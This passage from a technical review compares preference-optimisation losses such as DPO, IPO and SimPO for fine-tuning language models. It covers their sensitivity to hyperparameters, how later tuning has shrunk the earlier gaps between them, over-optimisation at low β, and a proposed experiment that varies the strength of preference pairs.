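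### How much a loss depends on good settings

A comparison of best scores doesn't tell developers what to expect if they can do only a few training runs. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines whole grids of settings for DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the response's length. The researchers trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on safety data after filtering out pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. The remaining pairs should have a clear winner on safety, although people might disagree about which response is more helpful.

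A reward model scored answers to prompts from the Helpful and Harmless dataset. The best runs of the three methods performed similarly. In a direct comparison, SimPO's best model won 51.1% of the time and DPO's won 47.5%; the rest were ties. Ahrabian and colleagues then compared the runs at the 75th percentile, which did better than three quarters of the runs with the same loss. DPO's win rate fell to 44.3%, and many DPO runs had barely improved on the starting model.

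The grids may exaggerate DPO's fragility. DPO's β ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while SimPO's ranged only from 1 to 2.5. Ahrabian and colleagues extended the ranges until the results levelled off or became very erratic, but a wider range includes more settings that perform poorly. The finding is useful for choosing from these grids but is weaker evidence about the losses themselves.

### How the 2024 rankings have held up

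Meng and colleagues' original 2024 tables cover four settings. Two used UltraFeedback's pairs, and two paired the best and worst of five answers according to the ranking model PairRM. SimPO had the highest length-controlled win rate in all four, and DPO beat IPO by 3.3 to 6.5 points.

Later tuning has closed many of these gaps. With a Llama-3-8B base model and UltraFeedback's pairs, the original scores were 22.0% for SimPO, 18.2% for DPO, 14.4% for IPO and 12.2% for ORPO. The later study used the same fine-tuning and preference data with Llama-3.1-8B, and all four losses scored between 26.8% and 28.3%. The newer base model may explain part of the rise, but better settings more likely explain why the spread shrank from about ten points to less than two.

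It remains unclear whether DPO or IPO performs better. *RainbowPO* tuned them separately and found DPO better on AlpacaEval 2. More recently, *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) trained OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on about 209,000 pairs. It averaged scores from 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and knowledge, which avoids a judge's bias towards long answers. DPO scored 41.0%, IPO 40.7%, SimPO 40.6% and KTO 40.3%, compared with 39.9% for the starting model. The settings came from earlier papers, and the paper gives no measure of how strong the pairs are.

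| Comparison | Strength of the pairs | DPO's lead over IPO, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, base models | Mixed external gaps | 3.3 and 3.8 |
| Meng and colleagues, instruction-tuned models | Mostly wide external gaps | 4.7 and 6.5 |
| *Dynamic Target Margins*, four models | Mostly wide external gaps | −1.5 to 8.5 |
| *Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Llama chat | Mixed external gaps | −1.4 and 0.2 |
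| *Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, mathematics | Correct against incorrect | 0.2 and 0.5 |
| Dutulescu and colleagues | Not reported | 0.4 |

DPO's largest leads come from pairs with wide gaps, but this doesn't show that wide gaps favour DPO, because tuning explains the pattern at least as well. On the same UltraFeedback pairs, DPO led by 3.8 points with one Llama base model and trailed by 1.4 with another after a broader tuning search.

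### Over-optimisation since 2024

In the 2024 experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues with DPO, IPO and SLiC, win rates could fall as training continued. Dutulescu and colleagues varied β in DPO and found that the average score peaked near β = 0.02, fell sharply below that, and had almost collapsed at 0.002. In the study with the common protocol, however, 0.003 was the best value for Llama-3.1-8B. The learning rates may explain the difference, since the OLMo runs by Dutulescu and colleagues used a rate ten times as high. A low β lets the model move further from the reference model, which is harmful mainly when the updates are large.

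Dutulescu and colleagues' method, GAW-PO, did not collapse. It compares the gradient of each token in the rejected response with the gradients of chosen responses. If lowering a token's probability would also weaken the chosen responses, the token gets a smaller weight. By the paper's formula, every rejected token keeps between 27% and 73% of its weight in DPO. At β = 0.002, its average score was 47.8%, well above DPO's best. Random or uniform weights with the same mean did worse, so the gain doesn't come only from pushing rejected responses down less.

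GAW-PO keeps DPO's logistic function, so a hard label still gives it an infinite target gap, but it remained stable for a full epoch at a β at which DPO collapsed. An infinite target gap is therefore not enough to make a model collapse within an epoch. The decline seems to come at least partly from damage to text that good and bad responses share.

### What else differs between comparisons

Several other factors can produce differences as large as those between the losses:

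- **Tuning effort.** Fan and colleagues list three settings for DPO, four for IPO and 24 for SimPO. The lowest β and τ for DPO and IPO are both 0.01, above the best values for Llama-3.1-8B in the study with the common protocol. Papers can also inherit such limits, as when Gao and colleagues took most of their comparison scores from Meng and colleagues.
- **Length.** Arena-Hard, as Meng and colleagues used it, has no correction for length. A method called contrastive preference optimisation beat SimPO there on one Mistral model, by 22.6% to 21.0%, but its answers were about 50% longer on average across their experiments.
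- **The judge.** Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no further training, has a length-controlled win rate of 22.9% in *RainbowPO*, 26.0% in Meng and colleagues' tables and 28.2% in the γ-PO paper. The last of these warns that scores depend on the version of the evaluation software.
- **Pair selection.** When Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with ArmoRM, IPO's score on Llama-3 rose by 11.2 points, more than its distance from SimPO in either setting.

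### The experiment that is missing

None of these comparisons, including the most recent (October 2026), varies only the strength of the pairs. Im and Li's experiment on label noise comes closest, but it measured only ranking accuracy.

A direct test could start by collecting ten votes on each pair. The researchers would build three training sets of equal size, one with narrow majorities, one with near-unanimous preferences and one with a mixture. The sets would need to match in topic, answer length and the quality of the chosen responses, since these often vary with preference strength. Each set would have two versions, one with all ten votes per pair and one with a single vote per pair drawn at random.

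The researchers would give each loss the same number of tuning runs and repeat the best settings with several random seeds. Besides win rates, they would record the log-ratio gap, the chosen response's probability and the drift from the starting model throughout training.

Such a test could refute several predictions that follow from the formulas. With all ten votes, DPO's gaps should grow much faster than IPO's as agreement approaches 100%, and KTO should keep widening the gap even for pairs with narrow majorities. With single votes, the losses should distinguish weak pairs from strong ones only to the extent that the model generalises across similar pairs.

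The amount of computing would be manageable. Six losses, three sets, two versions and ten settings make 360 runs. Each run in the study with the common protocol took three to six hours on eight processors, so 360 runs would take about 9,000 to 17,000 processor-hours, before repeats. That study used about 15,600 processor-hours in total, and Ahrabian and colleagues used 86,000. Collecting the votes would be harder, because 10,000 pairs in each set would require 300,000 human judgements, and finding enough pairs at each level of agreement would require even more judgements.
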